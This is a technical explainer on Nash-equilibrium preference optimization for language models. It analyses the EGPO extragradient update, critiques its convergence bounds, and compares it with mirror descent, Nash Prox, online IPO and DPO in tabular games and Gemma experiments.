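θ̂ₜ = θₜ − ηβ(θₜ − θ_ref − Pπₜ/β),

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηβ(θₜ − θ_ref − Pπ̂ₜ/β).

The trial step moves the current logits θₜ a fraction ηβ of the way towards θ_ref + Pπₜ/β, the logits of the best regularized reply to the current policy πₜ. The real step also starts from θₜ and moves the same fraction of the way towards the logits of the best regularized reply to the trial policy.

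In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and η = 1, each step covers a tenth of the distance. Starting at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the KL divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0702 to 0.0626 after the first line alone, which is a mirror descent step, and to 0.0521 after the full EGPO update.

### Two gradients of a squared loss

EGPO avoids the nested optimization described in the previous section because each of its two updates is a single gradient step on a variant of the online IPO loss.

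The loss involves three responses. Two of them, y and y′, come from a uniform distribution over all responses, and the third, y″, comes from the opponent. With h(y, y′) the difference in log-ratios to the reference, as in ordinary IPO, the loss is the average of

(h(y, y′) − [P(y, y″) − P(y′, y″)]/β)².

If μ is the opponent's policy and |Y| the number of responses, the derivative with respect to the logit of y is

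(4/|Y|) · (θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − (Pμ)(y)/β),

apart from a constant common to all logits. A gradient step with learning rate ηβ|Y|/4 therefore reproduces the first line of EGPO when μ is the current policy, and the second when μ is the trial policy. Uniform sampling gives every logit the same factor, 4/|Y|. If the pairs came from the current policy, the factor would be 4πₜ(y), and rare responses would again move slowly.

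Zhou and colleagues also prove that noisy judgments can replace the exact win rates without biasing the gradient. Squaring a noisy target adds its variance to the loss, but that variance doesn't depend on the policy being trained. EGPO does require more sampling than ordinary online IPO, which needs two responses and one judgment. One EGPO gradient takes three responses and two judgments per pair, and each update needs two gradients.

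Uniform sampling is impractical for text because almost every sequence of tokens is meaningless. The language-model version samples from the current model at temperature 2, using only the ten most likely tokens at each position. The responses are more varied but still far from uniformly distributed. Temperature 2 roughly takes the square root of probability ratios, so a response that was 10²⁰ times as likely as another is still about 10¹⁰ times as likely.

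The regularized equilibrium remains a stationary point under any sampling distribution that covers all responses, because the bracket in the derivative is the same for every response at that point. But the speeds become unequal, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The language-model runs also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient, so the updates would not exactly match the two formulas even for a table of logits.

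### What the theorems imply for text

The main theorem lets every estimated win rate contain independent noise with mean zero. The noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², which means that large errors are at most as likely as under a normal distribution of about that variance. If

η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1),

then after T updates

E[KL(π_β, π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ · KL(π_β, π₀) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

The last iterate converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium when there is no noise. With noise, the bound falls at the same rate until it reaches a floor.

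A second theorem carries over Cen and colleagues' result for the original game. With exact updates and β = ε/(4 log |Y|), the last iterate reaches a duality gap of ε after about 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a uniform reference policy, which is unsuitable for a language model because text sampled from a uniform policy over token sequences is gibberish.

The step-size limit looks like an even bigger problem, because it leaves the first theorem, as stated, with no useful rate for text. With ten responses and β = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the divergence shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,100 updates. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses and β = 0.1, it guarantees the same reduction only about every 2 × 10⁴⁷¹ updates.

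*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) presents a rate that does not depend on |Y| as an advantage of its extragradient method over EGPO. EGPO's dependence on |Y| comes from its proof, not its algorithm. The proof bounds (p₁ − q₁)ᵀP(p₂ − q₂) by the largest row sum of P, which can be as large as |Y|, times the total absolute changes in the two policies. The inequality also holds with the largest entry of P, which is at most 1, in place of the row sum. The rest of the proof works with 1 in place of |Y|, so the limit becomes 1/(β + 3). Cen and colleagues had already proved a similar limit for the noiseless update.

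A similar correction gives a noise floor that shrinks with η, whereas the stated floor does not depend on η. The proof bounds the error in each update by a term of order ησ². This error is the product of the noise and the distance between the trial policy and the new policy, and the part of that distance caused by noise is itself proportional to η. Balancing the product against the negative KL term for the same distance reduces the bound to order η²σ² and the floor to at most 8ησ² log(3|Y|)/β, provided that η is at most the corrected limit. The floor also shrinks with the step size in the earlier calculation for the regularized game xy.

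For three responses and β = 0.1, the stated floor falls to 0.01 only if each gradient uses about 2,200 comparisons per response. With the sharper bound and η = 0.1, about 440 are enough.

Even with both corrections, the theorem does not describe language-model training. It assumes that every update estimates the win rate of every possible response and adjusts each logit separately. Actual training uses only a few responses per prompt, so the model has to generalize to the rest, and the theorem does not account for the resulting error.

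### Small games

Zhou and colleagues first tested EGPO on random preference tables with ten responses, using exact gradients. Its duality gap in the regularized game fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected from linear convergence. At β = 0.1 they used η = 0.1, about twice the limit in their theorem, which is further evidence that the factor |Y| is unnecessary.

EGPO had its largest advantage at β = 0.01. At larger β, plain mirror descent, which repeats only the first line of the update, did about as well. Mirror descent's exact update is the same as INPO's, so its last iterate also converges linearly if the steps are small enough, as they were in all these experiments. This is a stronger guarantee than the average-iterate rate of order 1/T that the EGPO paper cites when noting how well mirror descent did.

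The comparison used the same η for every method at a given β, so it did not test extragradient's main theoretical advantage, which is that it can take larger steps when the penalty is weak. It also ignored the method's main disadvantage, that each EGPO update requires two gradient computations. A fairer test would tune each method's step size and compare the methods by number of gradient computations.

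Two other baselines behaved as the theory suggests. Nash-MD converged linearly to a level above zero. Online IPO with pairs from the current policy did not converge linearly even with exact gradients, probably because it updates rare responses slowly.

### The Gemma-2-2B experiment

For the language-model test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to judge pairs of responses, and treated its judgments as the true preferences. Another copy, fine-tuned to follow instructions, was both the reference policy and the starting point for training. They ran each method on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for ten epochs (passes through the prompts), with β = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens.

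They then compared each method's ten checkpoints with the reference, on 100 test prompts with ten responses each. Next, they ran pairwise comparisons among the two best checkpoints from each method. "Mirror descent" in the table is EGPO without its second step.

| method | best checkpoint against the reference | epoch 10 against the reference | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|---|
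| EGPO | 77.4% | 75.2% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| mirror descent | 72.8% | 70.7% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 66.3% | 51–53% |
| online IPO | 66.8% | 65.2% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient version | 55.2% | 53.1% | 74% |

The comparison with mirror descent is the most informative, because the two methods used the same loss, sampling rule and optimizer settings and differed only in the second step. A win rate of about 57% suggests that the second step helped.

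Part of EGPO's advantage could come from extra computation, because the methods were trained for the same number of epochs but each EGPO update needs two gradients. Zhou and colleagues write that EGPO effectively spends two consecutive iterations on each update. If those iterations use successive batches, EGPO computed as many gradients as mirror descent but made only half as many updates. If they use the same batch, EGPO computed twice as many gradients.

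The EGPO results allow a rough check of the less favourable case. After five epochs, EGPO had computed no more gradients than a one-gradient method computes in ten. Its five-epoch checkpoint won 55.4% of comparisons against Nash-MD's ten-epoch checkpoint and 57.9% against mirror descent's eight-epoch checkpoint. Extra gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although this isn't a controlled test, because all runs followed a learning-rate schedule set for ten epochs.

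The lead over MPO is much less certain. If the 1,000 comparisons behind each win rate were independent, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points, but it may be larger because the comparisons share 100 prompts. The four results against MPO, from 50.6% to 53.1%, are within about two standard errors of a tie. Each method was also trained only once, so the differences may partly reflect random variation between training runs.

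Choosing the best checkpoints on the same prompts used for the final comparison favours methods whose results fluctuate. MPO's win rate against the reference rose from 58.5% to 71.9% between the sixth and seventh epochs, then fell to 66.3% by the tenth. Last-iterate theorems concern the final checkpoint, where EGPO leads MPO by about nine points, compared with about five at the best checkpoints. EGPO's win rate also fell, by two points over the last two epochs.

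### Did the trial step help for the reason the theory gives?

The theory predicts only a small advantage for extragradient updates at β = 0.1. With the largest steps the convergence theorems allow, reducing the KL divergence from equilibrium by a factor of a million takes at most about 350 gradients with magnetic mirror descent and about 290 with the predictive update. Mirror descent also did about as well as EGPO in the small games once β was large enough. The 57% win rate may therefore have a cause other than the faster convergence of exact updates. Training was noisy and probably far from finished, and using the same learning-rate schedule for all methods may have favored EGPO over mirror descent.

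The experiment also showed little sign of the cycles that make a trial step valuable. All the pairwise results fit a single ranking, from best to worst: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, the policy gradient version of Nash-MD and the reference. MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD head to head, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the judge's preferences are non-transitive. But both methods beat the reference, so this is not a cycle. There may still be cycles among individual responses, but the win rates between models give no evidence of them.

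Implementation choices mattered at least as much as the trial step. Mirror descent beat online IPO about 58% of the time. Their losses are closely related, but mirror descent samples its pairs more evenly and compares them with a separate opponent's response. The squared-loss version of Nash-MD won about 70% of comparisons against the policy gradient version, although both implement the same theoretical algorithm. Zhou and colleagues also corrected an error in a widely used library's Nash-MD trainer, which sampled from the wrong policy in some configurations.

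The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the results. This is reasonable for a method meant to solve the game the judge defines, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the results. In one published sample, a user asks how to design realistic escape methods for a game about "knocking over" a convenience store. The EGPO model replies that this would be a crime and suggests making a puzzle game, while the mirror descent model starts to describe the gameplay. Zhou and colleagues praise EGPO's answers for explaining the harm and offering a safe alternative, but a game designer might well prefer the mirror descent model's answer.

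Zhou and colleagues did not estimate the duality gap of the trained models. A direct test would be to train one new model to beat the final EGPO model and another to beat the mirror descent model, using the same judge for both, and compare how often each one wins.

### From mirror-prox to self-play policy gradient

Tiapkin and colleagues' first version of Nash Mirror Prox was very similar to EGPO. It also computes a trial policy, then returns to the starting policy and takes the real step against the trial policy. Unlike EGPO, it handles the KL penalty exactly in both steps, as magnetic mirror descent does. They proved that the last iterate converges linearly, with an error that shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2β per update. Even in that version, the practical algorithm for language models replaced the two explicit steps with a moving average of parameters.

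The 2026 version of the paper is built around the proximal point method, which extragradient approximates, and no longer has the two-step extragradient method as its main proposal. The new analysis begins with self-play policy gradient, a simpler algorithm that is closer to what developers run. The model samples two responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and the model takes one gradient step to raise its regularized payoff against a frozen copy of itself. The theory covers sampled gradients, clipped to limit rare extreme values, and policies that are not represented as tables.

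The best reply changes with every update, so the proof requires the stability condition described earlier, βm ≥ G². It also requires batches that grow over the run, because a random error in one step changes the opponent and therefore the best reply.

With a single prompt and a policy stored as a table of logits, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With many prompts and a general class of policies, the counts rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the first case needs 10,000 comparisons and the second needs 100 million.

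The outer loop described earlier removes the need for a large β. If its extra penalty has strength β_target, each round solves a game with total penalty λ = β + β_target, and λ replaces β in the stability condition.

However, the λ that the proof requires can be enormous. For a table of logits, the constant m contains high powers of the smallest reference probability, and the condition holds only if λ is larger than one divided by the square of that probability. With 100 responses and a uniform reference, λ must be above 10,000. The paper's experiment with 100 actions used a λ of 0.11, although it trained a neural network, for which nobody knows the constants. The guarantee explains why a second penalty can help but, like EGPO's theorem, reveals little about a practical training run.

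### A slowly moving target

Nash Prox is the practical version. It trains on pairs of responses from the current model, like online IPO, but measures each log-probability against a weighted combination of two models: the fixed reference and a target model that trails behind the current one. After each step, the parameters of the target become

θ_target ← (1 − κ)·θ_target + κ·θ.

With κ = 0.01, for example, the target takes roughly 100 steps to catch up with the current model. Over that many steps, the model in effect solves a game with the stronger penalty λ.

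Tiapkin and colleagues set β_target to 10β and decrease κ with the step t as 1/(ct + 1). In their tests, a target that moved gradually did better than one that was reset to the current model at fixed intervals.

EGPO and Nash Prox thus approximate the same implicit method in different ways. EGPO computes two gradients for every update and keeps only the second. Nash Prox computes one gradient per update and stores an extra set of parameters for the whole run. It must also evaluate the log-probabilities of its responses under the target model, which takes much less compute than generating and judging new responses.

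### EGPO in a second group's tests

Tiapkin and colleagues compared EGPO and Nash Prox in rock-paper-scissors, with β = 0.01 and a reference policy that plays one response 61% of the time. They plotted the results against the number of gradient evaluations, so the comparison counted EGPO's second gradient in each update. Both methods followed steadier paths than online IPO. EGPO's trial step was especially effective early in the run, and Nash Prox did better later.

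The learning rate η shrank in proportion to 1/√t, which may explain this pattern. As η shrinks, the pull from a trial step, which is of order η², weakens faster than the pull from a penalty, which is of order η.

In another experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues trained a neural network on games with 100 actions each. Each game's payoff table depended on four random numbers, which the network received as input. The preferences could contain cycles, and β was again 0.01. They tried five learning rates for each method and averaged the results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium. Online DPO diverged, which they attribute to the fact that it solves a different problem. They conclude that EGPO's two steps did not stabilize training in this setting.

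This is a more direct test of game solving than the Gemma-2-2B experiment, because it measured how much an opponent could gain and used a weak penalty, where extragradient should have its largest advantage. The result counts against the idea that convergence in tabular games carries over to neural networks. One possible cause is noise, since extragradient relies on a small difference between two gradients and every batch contained a new random sample of games. Another is that the games share a network, so a step that helps in one game changes the policy in all the others. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and it used small networks designed by the developers of a competing method.

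### The Gemma-3-4B comparison

Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of their language-model runs. They estimated that it would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly because the published code repeatedly moves the optimizer's state out of memory and back. They excluded Nash-MD as well, because it has to sample from a mixture of two models.

The GPU-hour estimate is for one implementation, and much of the overhead is probably avoidable. Both groups trained only adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, so a trial step needs a copy of the adapter and its optimizer state, not the whole model. Each update still requires computing a second gradient.

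The remaining methods started from a fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and trained for one epoch on about 80,000 prompts. A 2-billion-parameter model judged responses during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model did the final evaluation. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons that the row's method won against the column's method.

| | starting model | online DPO | online IPO | Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
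| online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% | 46.6% |
| online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – | 43.7% |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for the comparisons between trained models are ±1.7 percentage points, so sampling noise in the evaluation doesn't explain these differences. But the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and they leave out the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the evaluator's verdict changed when the two responses swapped places. Counting those comparisons as ties would reduce the 56.3% to about 54%.

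The trailing target accounts for only part of Nash Prox's advantage over online IPO. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best Nash Prox run used β = 0.001, while the best runs of the other two methods used 0.01. Nash Prox therefore aimed at the equilibrium of a more weakly regularized game. They chose the settings by win rate against the starting model, using the same evaluator as in the final comparison.

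Online DPO had diverged in the neural-network test, but on ordinary prompts with an independent judge it produced a better model than online IPO. This is a problem for the game-theoretic approach, because online IPO aims at the regularized equilibrium and online DPO does not. If preferences over these responses are mostly transitive, finding the exact equilibrium matters less than how well a method performs under noise, different learning rates and a new judge.

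### Optimistic updates for language models

An optimistic method such as ONPO could provide a similar correction with one gradient per update. According to a table by Chen and colleagues, ONPO's average policy has the same order of convergence in the original game as EGPO's last iterate, but ONPO must solve an inner optimization problem at every update.

ONPO's last iterate may also converge, since ONPO is closely related to optimistic multiplicative weights, whose last iterate converges in preference games with a full-support equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues left ONPO out of their experiments because it is not designed for the regularized game, and Tiapkin and colleagues did not include it among their baselines either.

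Zhou and colleagues list EGPO's use of two iterations per update as a limitation and call for designs that need fewer samples but keep linear last-iterate convergence. Cen and colleagues proved that the optimistic version of the predictive update already has this convergence when the policy is a table of logits. It is less clear whether the result holds for a language model, because the stored gradient comes from a different batch of prompts.

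Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared their robust method, which uses optimistic updates, with Nash-MD, which uses mirror descent, on language tasks. Besides the earlier summarization test, they ranked candidate continuations of film reviews for several groups of annotators with different tastes. The robust policy beat the Nash-MD policy under most of the altered preferences they tried. Because the robust method also trains for a different objective, these results don't show how much the optimistic update contributed.
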